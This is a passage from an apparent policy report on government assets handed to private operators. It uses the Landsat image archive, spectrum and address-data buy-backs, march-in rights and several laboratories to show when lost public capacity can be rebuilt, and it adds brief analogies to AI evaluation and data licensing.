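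Even at these prices, sales could not pay for the system. Ray Williamson puts the cost of operating it at $25–40 million a year, of which sales could recover only about $10 million. The Landsat 6 satellite alone would cost the government about another $220 million, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Remotely Sensed Data From Space* (1992). To recover that over five years, EOSAT would have had to sell 10,000 images a year at $4,400 each, with nothing left for operating costs. In 1989 the USGS data centre sold about 9,100 digital tapes, at an average price of about $1,000. That same year NOAA ran out of operating money and told EOSAT to switch the satellites off, but protests from Congress and users kept them running.

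In 1992 Congress returned the programme to the government. Military planners had relied on satellite images in the Gulf War, climate researchers wanted a long record of changes on land, and the French satellite SPOT threatened to take over the market. Officials had also concluded that no private company was likely to supply images on the scale federal agencies needed.

The law did not cancel EOSAT's contract, so the government had to negotiate. Under an agreement that took effect in June 1995, EOSAT kept operating Landsats 4 and 5 and selling recent images to the public for $4,400 each. USGS could charge federal agencies and researchers affiliated with government programmes $425 for each image it held, and they could share the images with one another for non-commercial work. It could also sell images more than ten years old to anyone. EOSAT's successor gave up its remaining rights in 2001,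 nine years after Congress passed the law.

From 1999 a Landsat image cost about $600, and in 2008 the US government began making the whole archive free. Sales of images from Landsat 7, the newest satellite at the time, had peaked at 19,000 in the 2001 financial year. Users downloaded a million free images by August 2009 and more than 160 million by 2023, according to USGS's *Fifteen years of Open Data Allows Advancements in Landsat Use and Research* (2023). These figures exaggerate the growth in use because people download free images they would not have bought. Faster internet connections also contributed to the rise in downloads.

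The government gave up little by making the images free. Barb Ryan, a former official who helped bring about the change, said in a 2020 USGS article that most buyers had been spending federal money anyway. Agencies were paying the administrative costs of selling images to one another.

### What better access did for research

Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan (2020), in *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science*, tried to measure how much the restrictions had held back research. They searched a database of academic literature for work published between 1975 and 2005 that used or mentioned Landsat, and found about 24,000 publications by more than 34,000 authors. They then used software to pick out place names in the titles and abstracts, and matched the publications to almost 3,000 locations.

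The number of Landsat publications grew quickly before 1985, stalled during the commercial decade and rose sharply after 1995. But much else changed in the 1990s, so Nagaraj and colleagues looked for places where better access should have mattered more. Each Landsat image covers a fixed block of land about 115 miles square, and by 1985 clouds and technical faults had left some blocks with many good images and others with few. If cost was holding research back, cheaper images should have helped most in the blocks with many good images.

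The researchers therefore divided the blocks at the median number of good images and compared how research on each group changed after 1995. They controlled for each block's usual number of publications and for trends that affected all blocks in a given year. Publications about blocks with more images tripled relative to the others, and highly cited publications increased sixfold. The chance that a block had any publication in a given year rose by about 50 percent.

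Access also improved for the blocks with few images, and the comparison leaves out whatever they gained, so these figures don't show that Landsat research tripled worldwide. The factor of 6 is based on much less data than the factor of 3, because there was only about one highly cited publication a year for every 500 blocks on average.

The design also cannot separate the effect of lower prices from that of free sharing, since both changed in 1995. The size of the price cut is uncertain too. Nagaraj and colleagues describe a fall from $4,400 to $2,500. Draeger and colleagues, who worked at the USGS data centre, report that recent images still cost the public $4,400, while eligible researchers paid $425. USGS had also begun selling images from Landsat's older sensor to everyone for $200 in 1993, two years before the study's cutoff.

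Cheaper computers are a more serious problem for the study. They would also have helped most where there were many images to process, so comparing blocks does not remove their effect. However, computers had been getting cheaper throughout the decade when Landsat research stalled. Landsat publications also grew faster after 1995 than a sample of more than 50,000 other publications in earth and environmental science, and further improvements in access in 1999 and 2001 had separate effects. The study is therefore good evidence that the restrictions had held research back, but its exact multiples are less certain.

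Researchers with less money appear to have gained most, since much of the growth came from lower-ranked universities and poorer countries. Publications by people who had not used Landsat during the commercial era covered 3,982 places that no earlier Landsat publication had studied, while publications with at least one established user covered 1,965. In China, for example, researchers used the images to study a freshwater snail that spreads disease in Sichuan. These comparisons describe who entered the field but do not prove that better access was the reason.

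Most of this loss was reversible, because the images from the commercial years still existed and researchers began to use them soon after the terms improved. The delay itself could not be reversed, and anyone who needed the researchers' findings in 1990 had to make decisions without them.

### Whether EOSAT widened use

Some evidence favours EOSAT. The Office of Technology Assessment called commercialisation "only partially successful", while some members of Congress judged it more harshly. The Office found that EOSAT had streamlined operations and distribution and earned enough to support its work without government money, but not enough to pay for new satellites. Nagaraj and colleagues also credit the company's substantial marketing with popularising the images.

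According to figures collected by Draeger and colleagues, American sales revenue rose from $5.8 million in 1985 to $14.6 million in 1991. But it had grown just as fast over the previous six years, from $2.2 million in 1979. Ray Williamson partly credits the later growth to SPOT, whose aggressive selling created customers for both companies. Cheaper computers also made the images useful to more people.

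EOSAT's marketing probably increased use among customers who could pay, even as its prices reduced scientific use. By the late 1980s those customers were mainly a few government agencies and some ambitious companies, while universities, local governments and poorer countries were buying much less.

This was also a poor test of private management in general. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that EOSAT had to sell images from satellites the government had designed for its own needs, and that the law let it charge only one price for each product.

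### Images that nobody took

Lower prices could not help a researcher whose study area had no images. An advisory committee for the national archive was worried about such gaps and asked for an investigation. Goward, Arvidson and colleagues (2006), in *Historical Record of Landsat Global Coverage*, mapped the US archive's holdings by year and season, and compiled a chronology of events that might explain what was missing. They found gaps of varying size, which seemed to reflect both technical problems and administrative decisions. Many users had wrongly assumed that the satellites recorded continuously.

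Before 1985, Landsat's managers generally tried to photograph all the world's land at least once a year, so that images would exist if somebody later needed them. EOSAT concentrated on images for which it had a buyer. This made commercial sense, because unsold images cost money to collect and earned nothing. But some people who would later have valued a 1988 image of a remote forest were too young to order one at the time.

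Other gaps had technical causes unrelated to EOSAT. The first three satellites carried tape recorders to store images of places beyond the reach of American ground stations, but none of the recorders lasted as long as planned. Landsats 4 and 5 instead sent such images through relay satellites, but the relay system was not fully working until 1989. In 1986 Landsat 5 could reach only the eastern relay satellite, so the US archive has reasonable coverage of Europe and Africa for that year but none of Asia or Australia. Landsat 5's transmitter for the relay link failed in 1987.

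| Cause of gaps in the US archive | Period | Would a public operator have avoided it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tape recorders on Landsats 1–3 failed | 1970s and early 1980s | No, these satellites were public |
| The relay system was incomplete | Until 1989 | No |
| Landsat 5's relay transmitter failed | From 1987 | No |
| EOSAT collected mainly what customers wanted | From 1985 into the 1990s | Probably, if it had enough money |

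Commercial operation accounts for only some of the gaps from those years. *Characterizing the Landsat Global Long-Term Data Record*, by Arvidson, Goward and Williams, lists commercialisation among several causes but does not give the number of images lost to each. The causes also overlap. An image of Siberia from 1988 may be missing because nobody ordered it, but Landsat 5 could not have sent it to the United States even if someone had.

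A public programme without a secure budget might have done no better. The administration had considered ending Landsat, and when the satellites were nearly shut down in 1989, the immediate cause was a shortage of government money.

### Recovering copies from abroad

Landsat receiving stations in other countries held some of the images missing from the US archive. From the beginning, the United States had encouraged other countries to build these stations, partly to promote goodwill and the peaceful use of space. The stations paid an annual fee and recorded images of their regions. By 2006 they held an estimated four million images, compared with about 1.9 million in the US archive.

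Many of these images were on ageing tapes. A company that assembled world maps from Landsat images in the early 2000s found that many old images were unavailable because the tapes had deteriorated. *Imaging the Past*, by Rocchio and Campbell, describes how USGS began to gather the foreign collections in 2010. Technicians cleaned the tapes by hand, baked them to remove moisture and repaired obsolete machines to read them. Engineers then had to work out how each station had formatted its data. They could process only about two and a half of the oldest tapes a day. Pakistan alone sent 2,540 tapes, which would take about 1,000 days at that rate.

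By September 2016 the effort had added 3.9 million images, more than half of everything then in the US archive, and by late 2019 it had added more than five million. In *The global Landsat archive*, Wulder, White and colleagues (2016) compared the gain from the first 3.2 million images, plus 2.3 million more they had located, to two additional Landsat 5 missions.

This recovery depended on copies that other governments had chosen to keep. The stations could record only what a satellite sent while it was within range, so they could not help with places that no station covered. USGS also had to set aside some data that it could not yet read. A gap in one archive therefore does not prove that an image never existed, but a surviving copy can become unreadable if nobody maintains it.

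### When the value lies in continuity

Landsat images are most useful in series. Two images taken ten years apart can show that a forest has disappeared, but not whether it burned in one summer or loggers cleared it gradually. The company had to combine images from 1987 to 1993 to assemble its world map for "about 1990", so the images of neighbouring areas can be six years apart.

The measurements also have to be comparable over time. During the commercial period the operators let the calibration of Landsats 4 and 5 lapse, which made it harder to tell a change on the ground from a change in the sensor. Scientists later recovered some of the calibration by comparing Landsat 5 with Landsat 7, which was possible because both were in orbit at the same time.

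A government that cannot afford both to collect a record and to distribute it widely should therefore usually protect collection and storage first. A later government can lower the price of stored images, but it cannot recover images that were never taken.

Still, not every image is worth taking. A Landsat satellite passes over the same place about every 16 days, and one missed pass over a desert may lose almost no useful information. Other satellites could sometimes fill the gap, although SPOT photographed a much narrower strip and the weather satellites of the time showed details only about a kilometre across, compared with 30 metres for Landsat's newer sensor. Missing a whole growing season, or covering a region irregularly for a decade, does much more damage to the record.

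A private operator could also keep a continuous record if the government paid it to photograph places for which it had no customers. The same applies to river-level measurements, disease registers and records of how AI models behave over time. By contrast, address data that a government has sold still exists, and a later government can try to buy back the right to use it.

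## Legal rights that a later government must buy back

When a government hands radio frequencies or address lists to private companies, the companies' legal rights usually survive a change of policy. A later government could physically take back the frequencies or lists, but it has to wait until the rights end or pay their owners, unless the state has kept a power to override those rights.

### How a right outlasts the policy that created it

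Ownership is the hardest right to undo because it has no end date. The US Constitution lets the government take private property for public use only if it pays just compensation, which courts usually measure by market value. In Britain, Parliament can pass a law to take back almost anything, but the European Convention on Human Rights normally requires compensation reasonably related to the property's value. In *Lithgow v United Kingdom* (1986), the European Court of Human Rights upheld the compensation Britain had paid for nationalising aircraft and shipbuilding companies, and held that aims such as economic reform can justify paying less than full market value.

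Most licences and contracts expire, so a government that waits may regain control without paying. But licence holders who have invested in equipment expect renewal, and some laws give them a strong claim to it. A government that breaks a contract early generally has to compensate the other party for lost profit. Negotiating an exit can take years, as it did with EOSAT's rights over Landsat images.

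Investment treaties give foreign investors further protection. They typically require compensation for expropriation, often count intellectual property as an investment, and let investors take claims to an international tribunal. These claims can fail, as in 2017, when a tribunal rejected one that the American drug company Eli Lilly had brought against Canada after Canadian courts invalidated two of its patents. But a treaty can become relevant long after a sale if a foreign investor later buys the asset. A Czech-controlled group bought Royal Mail's parent company in 2025, so a British government that wanted Royal Mail's address data back would have to check whether any treaty protects the new owner.

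### Buying back television frequencies

For decades the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, gave free television licences to applicants it thought would serve the public. Under American law, a television licence confers no ownership of the frequency and lasts at most eight years. But since 1996 the law has made these licences valuable and close to permanent by requiring the FCC to renew the licence of any station that has served the public interest and committed no serious violations, without considering whether a rival would do better.

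Mobile phone companies later wanted many of the same frequencies. Congress authorised a buy-back in 2012, and the FCC began it in March 2016. Microwave Journal's *FCC's Broadcast Incentive Auction Frees 70 MHz for Mobile Broadband* describes the two linked auctions it used. In the reverse auction, the FCC offered each participating station a price and lowered it round by round. A station could drop out and keep broadcasting if the offer became too low. In the forward auction, mobile companies bid for the frequencies the sellers would give up.

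Mobile companies needed the same block of frequencies across most of the country, so one station in the middle of a block could have held out for a very high price. Congress prevented this by letting the FCC move the remaining stations to other channels, which meant a broadcaster could refuse to sell but could not insist on keeping a particular channel. Congress eventually set aside $2.75 billion to reimburse stations and others for the costs of these moves, according to the FCC.

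The FCC first tried to clear 126 megahertz, but broadcasters would have received about $86 billion, far more than the mobile companies were willing to pay. It reduced the target three times and settled on 84 megahertz, for which it paid $10.05 billion. The auction raised $19.8 billion, of which more than $7 billion went to the US Treasury, according to an FCC statement quoted in *Incentive Auction Closes*, on the website of Paul Milgrom, the economist who led the team that designed the auction rules. The total was well below many analysts' forecasts, according to Fortune (2017), but the Treasury still made money on frequencies that the government had originally given away.

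The FCC had a stronger position with satellite operators, which used a range of frequencies called the C-band to send television programmes to broadcasters and cable companies. In 2020 it ordered them to leave the lower 300 megahertz and offered $9.7 billion if they left by December 2023, two years before the compulsory deadline. They would also receive their moving costs, which SpaceNews put at up to $5.2 billion.

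| | Television, 2016–17 | First C-band clearing, 2020–23 |
|---|---|---|
| Frequencies cleared | 84 MHz | 300 MHz |
| Bids by mobile companies | $19.8 billion | $81.2 billion |
| Paid to holders for selling or leaving early | $10.05 billion | $9.7 billion |
| Moving costs | Up to $2.75 billion | Up to $5.2 billion |

The $9.7 billion therefore paid for an earlier move, not for the frequencies. At a discount rate of 7 percent, a two-year delay would have cut the value of frequencies worth $81 billion by about $10 billion, so the price was not obviously excessive. But the early move would go ahead only if operators due at least 80 percent of the money agreed. Intelsat was due $4.865 billion and SES $3.968 billion, or about 50 and 41 percent (Forrester, *FCC issues C-band order*, 2020), so either company could have blocked the plan on its own. Both finished clearing in August 2023, and SES had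 launched five new satellites to do it, according to Via Satellite's *Intelsat and SES Complete C-Band Spectrum Clearing* (2023).

In July 2026 the FCC approved a second clearing, of the next 160 megahertz. SatNews (2026) reports that the agency allocated $5.6 billion to SES, which has since merged with Intelsat, and $504 million to Eutelsat. As in the first clearing, the winners of the new licences will reimburse the satellite operators, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Adopts Upper C-Band Transition Order* (2026). The public still bears part of this cost indirectly, because bidders who expect to pay the previous holders billions will offer the government less.

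These buy-backs paid for themselves because the government resold the frequencies to mobile companies, which valued them more. A government that wants to give the public free use of an asset cannot recover the cost this way. The mobile companies also now hold rights that a later government may have to buy back.

### The Postcode Address File

Britain has never managed to buy back its national address list, the Postcode Address File, which the government sold when it privatised Royal Mail in October 2013. The file contains more than 28 million addresses with their postcodes, and shops, insurers and emergency services rely on it.

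The Open Data User Group, an official advisory body, had warned against this seven months earlier in *Don't sell our postcodes* (2013). It wrote that the Dutch government had sold its address file with its postal company, regretted it, and had to go to court to buy the file back at a reasonable price. In March 2014 a House of Commons committee called the British sale a mistake and concluded that the government had included the file to boost Royal Mail's share price, according to UK Parliament's *Sale of postcodes data was a 'mistake'* (2014). If so, the government gained little, since licence fees for the file made up about 0.3 percent of Royal Mail's revenue in 2011–12.

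Users kept some protection because a law from 2000 requires the file's owner to maintain it and supply it to anyone on reasonable terms, which can include a fee. The regulator Ofcom enforces those terms, so Royal Mail cannot simply refuse to supply the file, as a sole supplier otherwise could. But the law does not entitle anyone to publish the file or give it away.

#### What it would cost to buy back

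No government has published a price for buying the file outright. The closest official figure is £40 million a year for an open address product, from a ministerial answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Post Codes* (2015). A government advisory board had considered that unaffordable. In *ODUG response to PAF Advisory Board response* (2014), the Open Data User Group suggested paying Royal Mail £27 million a year, with protection against inflation, to make the file free. This matched the revenue Ofcom then considered reasonable.

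Most of either sum would pay for upkeep, which somebody has to fund whoever owns the file. Royal Mail attributed costs of £24.5 million a year to the file, so by these figures the licences earned a profit of about £2.5 million. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the right to that profit forever would be worth £50 million. But the user group thought Royal Mail overstated its costs, and lower costs would make the file more expensive to buy. If upkeep cost £15 million, for example, the profit would be £12 million and the right would be worth £240 million.

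The government could also provide free access without buying the file itself. *Here's the plan to actually liberate the Postcode Address File* (O'Malley, 2024) describes proposals to make free access part of Royal Mail's public service duties, or to have the state mapping agency, Ordnance Survey, buy a licence covering everyone. The government explored such a licence in 2016, but a minister later wrote that the likely price would have been poor value for money and that Royal Mail had no obligation to offer one.

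Meanwhile the state pays to use the file. Contracts Finder (2023) lists a £30.8 million contract that gives public bodies access from April 2023 to March 2028. That is about £6.2 million a year. The government awarded the contract to Royal Mail without competition.

Royal Mail has a reasonable case for the present arrangement. It told the government, in an email published by Boswarva (2024), that it needs the file to deliver the post, that more than 50,000 businesses have licences, and that fees help cover maintenance costs of about £30 million a year. Owen Boswarva, who campaigns for open address data, replies that local councils do most of the work of creating new addresses and that Royal Mail would have to maintain the file for its own deliveries anyway.

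#### Attempts to build a substitute

The Open Addresses project tried to build a free address list in 2014 and 2015 with about £400,000 of government money. It found no serious technical obstacle. But many public datasets might have contained Royal Mail's intellectual property, and it was unclear whether merely checking an address against the file gave Royal Mail rights over the checked list. The project avoided doubtful sources and collected only 1.7 million of about 30 million available addresses. According to the Open Data Institute's *Open Addresses*, insurers still thought the risk of legal action by Royal Mail was too high to cover.

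In 2016 the government promised up to £5 million to develop options for an open address register. It spent £517,000, nearly all of it on work by Ordnance Survey. A pilot that left out Royal Mail's data failed to capture accurately 4.2 million addresses, or 13 percent of the total, many of them in blocks of flats and halls of residence. Boswarva points out that the pilot treated all the address text in the national register as Royal Mail's property, even though councils had supplied much of it, and that Ordnance Survey earns money from its own address products. The pilot is therefore weak evidence that an open register is impossible.

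Contracts have extended the restrictions to data that public bodies create themselves. Under the public sector licence, new records that these bodies create using the file "may not be supplied" to anyone else except as the licence permits. Boswarva doubts that Royal Mail would own such records under ordinary copyright law, but the contract still restricts them.

Boswarva has since tried another route, asking more than 300 councils for the address lists they use to collect local taxes. In May 2026 Ordnance Survey and GeoPlace, a public body it owns jointly with local government, claimed that nearly all the lists he had published infringed their rights and Royal Mail's. He took down more than seven million records from 57 councils, although he had seen no evidence for the claim (Boswarva, 2026). By August, 97 councils had released more than ten million records, but the public could download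 fewer than four million of them. Another 19 councils had withdrawn their lists. Boswarva also reports in *Progress update* (2026) that Ordnance Survey and GeoPlace had dropped their objections to two councils' data, so at least part of their claim was too broad.

The government shows no sign of buying the file back. In February 2026 it told Parliament that the file was private property because of a decision taken at privatisation, according to Parallel Parliament's *Post Codes* (2026). Royal Mail raised its prices that October, and the PAF Advisory Board, which represents users, warned that the increases would endanger the file's position in the market. The board's *Minutes of meeting held at 13:00 on 15 October 2026* (2026) record both the warning and slight growth in licence numbers over the preceding six months, but the licence figures are too early to show how customers will respond.

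### March-in rights

The United States kept a power to override private rights when it let universities and companies own inventions made with federal research money. Under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, the agency that funded an invention can sometimes require the owner to license it to someone else. This power, called a march-in right, applies, for example, if the owner is not taking effective steps to bring the invention into use or is not meeting a health or safety need.

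No agency has ever used this power, according to GAO's *Information on Draft Guidance to Assert Government Rights Based on Price* (2026). The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, had received only eight petitions to use it by early 2024, according to Center Forward's *Bayh-Dole Act Basic* (2024). Several came from groups that objected to drug prices, and the NIH rejected these because it held that a high price did not justify marching in if patients could get the drug.

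The law requires owners to make inventions "available to the public on reasonable terms", and lawyers disagree about whether an excessive price breaks that condition. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which issues guidance on the Act, proposed in January 2021 to rule out march-in based only on price. In December 2023 it published draft guidance that would let agencies consider price, but it had not finalized it two years later.

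An owner can also appeal to the US Court of Federal Claims, and in some cases the agency cannot act until the appeal is over (Congressional Research Service, *Pricing and March-In Rights Under the Bayh-Dole Act*). A march-in right is therefore a poor tool in an emergency. It may still encourage owners to bring inventions to market, but this is hard to test because no march-in case has been completed.

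The government does not need to march in for its own work, because the Act separately gives it a free licence to use these inventions. That licence could help a public AI laboratory use a patented training method. But both powers cover only inventions that can be patented, so the Act does not oblige a company to hand over a trained model, a private dataset or the staff who know how to use them.

### AI arrangements that create similar rights

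When a government hires a company to test AI models, the company may own the tests. The standard US federal clause on data gives the government unlimited rights in data that a contractor first produces under the contract, but lets the contractor withhold data and software that it developed at its own expense. A company that brings its own questions and scoring software could therefore hand over the results and keep the tools, leaving the government unable to run the same tests on later models. The government could offer to buy the tools, but the company could demand a high price because the government would depend on them. If the contract also restricted results produced with those tools, as the address licence restricts new records, the government might be unable to share those results with another evaluator.

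A government that leases public land for a private AI data centre gives the tenant a property right. If it wants the land back early, it generally has to compensate the tenant for the remaining years and often for the buildings. In 2025 the US Department of Energy chose four of its sites for such data centres, including Paducah, where USEC once enriched uranium. The tenant can also take its computers away unless the terms of the lease prevent it. A lease of several decades would outlast many generations of AI chips, so the state could regain its land at the end without gaining any useful computing power.

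The cost of ending an exclusive data licence depends on how valuable the data has become. Suppose a health service sells a company the sole right to train AI models on its medical scans for 20 years. The company expects to earn £5.1 million a year, so it pays about £50 million, the present value of those earnings at a discount rate of 8 percent. Five years later the company is earning £12 million a year from the scans, and the government wants universities to use them too. The remaining 15 years are now worth about £103 million, twice what the company paid for all 20. If the company had been earning only £3 million a year, the government could have bought the rights back for about £26 million, but it would have had less reason to want them. After a buyout, the company would still keep the models it had already trained on the scans, unless the agreement required it to delete them.

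## When capacity was rebuilt, or letting it go did little harm

The Forensic Science Service and the American enrichment plants are well documented partly because their loss caused trouble. Committees rarely investigate transfers that nobody regrets, so anyone who studies only the famous failures will overestimate how often states lose capacity permanently. Governments have also taken laboratories back, and have sometimes given up work with little harm.

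### The National Physical Laboratory

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) maintains Britain's standards for measuring time, length, mass and other physical quantities. Serco began running the laboratory in October 1995, managing its research through a company called NPL Management Limited, while the state kept the laboratory's assets. *Management of scientific institutions NPL 1995–98* (Whelan, 2000) found that after three years the arrangement had cut costs and brought in younger scientists without harming scientific quality.

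In 2012 the science minister, David Willetts, decided not to extend Serco's contract. Willetts (2012) explained in *Future operation of the National Physical Laboratory (NPL)* that he wanted universities to take a long-term stake, which a fixed-term contract could not offer. After a short extension for the handover, the business department became the owner of NPL Management Limited on 1 January 2015. The company kept employing the staff, so the change of owner did not in itself break up any team. The universities of Surrey and Strathclyde became partners with seats on the board, but the state owns the whole company, according to NPL Management Limited (2026).

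Getting out of a separate contract for new buildings was much harder. In 1998 the government signed a 25-year agreement with Laser, a joint venture of Serco and the construction group John Laing, for more than 400 laboratories. Some had to be both very quiet and very steady in temperature, but Laser concluded that the air conditioning needed to keep the temperature steady would make them too noisy. From 2001 officials considered ending the contract for default at least three times, but their advisers warned that Laser might claim damages. The two sides agreed to end it in December 2004. The National Audit Office's *The Termination of the PFI Contract for the National Physical Laboratory* (2006) found that the department had spent about £122 million on buildings worth £85 million, while private companies had lost at least £100 million.

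The department's losses could have been larger, but it had kept a team of officials and advisers who knew the laboratory and the contract, and NPL's scientists could go on working in the old buildings. The department therefore never had to accept bad laboratories for lack of anywhere else to put people.

NPL is a doubtful example of rebuilding, because the state had never lost most of what it took back. It already owned the assets and paid for much of the research, and the scientists stayed where they were. Britain ended private management of two nuclear organisations in a similar way. The contract to run the National Nuclear Laboratory lapsed in 2013, and NucNet's *UK Strips Consortium Of Sellafield Contract* (2015) reports that ownership of Sellafield Ltd, which operates a large nuclear site, would return to a public body. These cases show that a state can replace a manager fairly easily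 if the organisation stays whole, but they offer little evidence about whether it can reassemble a team that has scattered.

Public ownership did not protect all of NPL's expertise either. In 2016 the laboratory planned up to 50 compulsory redundancies among about 780 staff so that it could move into quantum technology and data science. Prospect, the staff's trade union, warned that the laboratory might lose decades of experience before managers knew which skills they would need, according to Physics World's *Job cuts loom at UK’s National Physical Laboratory* (2016). NPL replied that no team would disappear and that it had more than 50 vacancies. An independent review that year rated most of its science as internationally leading, and by 2025 it employed the equivalent of 1,451 full-time staff. Neither fact shows whether the fields it left in 2016 would be easy to restart.

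### How often American local governments take services back

Surveys of American local governments give some idea of how common reversals are, which single cases cannot show. The International City/County Management Association periodically asks governments how they provide 67 services. Hefetz and Warner's *Privatization and its reverse* linked the same governments' answers across successive surveys and found services moving in both directions. Warner and Hefetz's *Insourcing and outsourcing* found that between 2002 and 2007 governments took services back about as often as they contracted new ones out.

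Warner (2017) gives figures for the following five years:

| How governments provided the service, 2007–2012 | Share |
|---|---|
| Themselves, in both years | 49% |
| Under contract, in both years | 30% |
| Themselves in 2007, under contract in 2012 | 11% |
| Under contract in 2007, themselves in 2012 | 10% |

In 2007, governments were contracting out 40 percent of these services, and by 2012 they had taken back a quarter of those. Their reasons included poor quality, disappointing savings, difficulty monitoring contractors and improvements in their own efficiency. Reversals were twice as common with for-profit firms as with other local governments.

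A quarter in five years is a high rate if contracting out is supposed to be irreversible. But the surveys record only that a service came back, not how much it cost to bring back. Some governments in the 30 percent may have wanted to take a service back and been unable to. Linked surveys can also show a change that never happened if a different official fills in the form and reads a question differently.

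The larger problem with the surveys is that most local services are easy to restart. A city that wants to collect its own rubbish again can buy lorries and hire people with experience elsewhere. In Williamson's terms these are generic assets, unlike a national measurement laboratory. The surveys are therefore best read as an estimate for capacity that is easy to rebuild.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

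Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 because its members depended on the executive branch for expert advice about technology. When Congress stopped funding it in 1995, the OTA had about 140 full-time staff, cost about $22 million a year, and had produced some 750 assessments, background papers and other documents.

Opponents of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) thought others could do its work. According to *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, the Senate Republican Policy Committee suggested that the Congressional Research Service could probably take over many of OTA's duties. OTA's staff disagreed. In *The OTA Legacy*, they wrote that the Research Service provided quick information and the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office, GAO) mainly evaluated existing programmes, whereas OTA produced longer and more technical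 studies.

Members of Congress have tried repeatedly to bring back the Office of Technology Assessment. They introduced bills in 2003 and 2004, and the House Science Committee held hearings in 2006 and 2019. In 2019 the House voted to give the office $6.0 million, roughly a quarter of its old budget even before adjusting for inflation, but the final law included no money for it. Reformers have also proposed similar bodies under new names, such as the Congressional Office of Technology in the Ash Center's *Building a Modern Congressional Technology Assessment Office* (2024).

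GAO has filled part of the gap. It began with pilot studies in 2002 and had completed 16 technology assessments by 2019, or fewer than one a year. OTA had averaged more than 30 publications a year, though many were much shorter than a full assessment. In 2019 GAO opened an office for science and technology with 49 analysts and planned to expand it to 140, which would make it about as large as OTA had been.

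Building up GAO as a substitute also weakened the case for restoring OTA. In 2018 Congress asked for a study of whether it needed a separate body for scientific advice. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, the National Academy of Public Administration, which carried out the study, did not evaluate restoring OTA, because Congress had spent years building up GAO instead.

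This may not count as a failure to rebuild, since Congress never made a serious attempt. The law that created OTA is still in force, and many of OTA's reports are online. To revive it, Congress would have to provide money and re-establish two supervisory bodies, which is much easier than building an enrichment plant. OTA lacked enough votes, and some members may have had good reasons for withholding theirs, since critics had called its reports slow, costly and sometimes biased. If GAO's office now does the job well enough, Congress lost less than OTA's admirers believe. But that office took 24 years to reach even its initial size, and nobody has measured how much worse Congress's decisions were in the meantime.

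### The research network that became the commercial internet

The US National Science Foundation set up NSFNET in 1985 to connect university researchers to five supercomputer sites. By 1990, private companies owned the physical circuits and managed many of the networks attached to NSFNET. According to Technics History's *Internet Ascendant, Part 2* (2020), Stephen Wolff, who ran the foundation's networking programme, believed the government should create the first demand for network services and leave once companies could meet it.

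The foundation took about three years to leave. Merit, which operated the network, sets out the steps in *Retiring the NSFNET Backbone Service* (2019). The foundation published a draft plan for comment in 1992 and invited bids in May 1993. Early in 1994 it chose three providers to run exchange points, where carriers could pass traffic to one another, and two organisations to coordinate the routes between networks. It also paid the telephone company MCI to build a faster network for research. It then kept the old backbone running for another year, until April 1995, while users moved.

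Researchers therefore still had a publicly funded network, and everyone else could choose among commercial carriers. The committee that oversaw USEC had no comparable plan.

Supporters of privatizing the internet backbone often point to the network's later growth. In *Happy Birthday, Backbone*, Kende (2015) notes that the number of internet users rose from 16 million in 1995 to more than three billion 20 years later. This is weak evidence that privatization helped, since the internet spread in countries with very different policies, but it does show that privatization did not stop the network from developing.

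Kesan and Shah, in *Fool Us Once Shame on You—Fool Us Twice Shame on Us*, criticise the foundation's handling of the handover and say governments should learn from it before they privatise anything similar. One serious objection is that the foundation paid for places where carriers could exchange traffic but left large carriers free to decide which smaller ones to deal with and on what terms. When WorldCom bought MCI in 1998, American and European competition authorities made MCI sell its internet business first, because the combined company would have controlled too much of the backbone. Competition between carriers survived partly because regulators defended it, and the foundation might have secured better terms while it still controlled the network everyone used.

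### The Laboratory of the Government Chemist

The Laboratory of the Government Chemist has refereed disputes over food analysis since 1875. On 31 March 1996 the government sold it to a company owned in equal shares by its managers and staff, the investment firm 3i and the Royal Society of Chemistry. The agreed price was £360,000, according to parliamentary answers recorded in Hansard (*Laboratory of the Government Chemist*). But the laboratory had traded worse than expected in its last year, and after an adjustment the government instead paid the buyer £369,000. It paid another £1.96 million for building work it would otherwise have had to do itself.

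The laboratory kept its public duties after the sale. The law still required a Government Chemist, and the laboratory's chief executive, Richard Worswick, kept the post. Nearly all the staff moved to the new company, known as LGC, and Hansard (1996) records that the department guaranteed it work after the sale. The referee service has continued for 30 years with public funding. In October 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) signed a £1.95 million contract with LGC for the service.

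LGC also grew into a successful business. In 2011 the think tank CentreForum compared seven privatised British laboratories with seven state-run ones and three run by contractors, and concluded that private ownership or management gave better value. But Research Professional News' *Time to consider privatising research labs, argues report* (2011) notes that the state-run laboratories had all met their financial targets and that two of the privatised ones had suffered large falls in income. Imran Khan, who directed the Campaign for Science and Engineering, objected that such decisions are "very hard to reverse".

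Khan's point applies to LGC even though the service has survived. The state kept the duty to have a referee but sold the laboratory that does the work, and several private equity firms have since owned the company. DSIT's advance notice of the next contract, for 2026 to 2030, already named LGC in its title. Some staff left when LGC moved its laboratories to Guildford in 2025. Officials told an advisory group that LGC's "compelling case" had helped to win more money for the service, according to the Government Chemist's *GC PEG minutes and actions* (2026). The service may well have needed the money, but a sole supplier is also in a good position to ask for it.

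Privatisation can also do harm even when the service survives. *We lost a type of job for a type of person*, an oral history of former government scientists, describes a kind of scientific career that has largely disappeared from Britain. The interviews concern defence and building laboratories, so they are only indirect evidence about the Government Chemist.

### Conditions that separate the cases

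Four conditions might explain why these organisations fared so differently: competing suppliers, a public core that the state kept, preserved records and a political sponsor.

| | Competing suppliers | Public core | Preserved records | Political sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Physical Laboratory | Few or none | Assets, funding and expert officials | Yes | The science minister |
| Office of Technology Assessment | Partial substitutes | Only the law | Published reports | Too few votes |
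| NSFNET | Several carriers | A new research network | Of little importance | The foundation itself |
| Government Chemist | No obvious rival | A legal duty and funding | Files up to 1996 | The department that sold it |

The evidence best supports keeping a public core. In the three cases that went well, the state kept something that continued to function, whereas OTA left behind a law with no staff or money. But the core has to be usable, and the enrichment plants the US government kept were obsolete.

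Competition made the NSFNET handover possible, but it was not necessary at NPL. In 2025 DSIT gave NPL a £15.8 million contract without inviting other bids because it found no technically suitable competitor. Competition that exists at the time of a transfer also may not last, as the forensic market in England and Wales showed.

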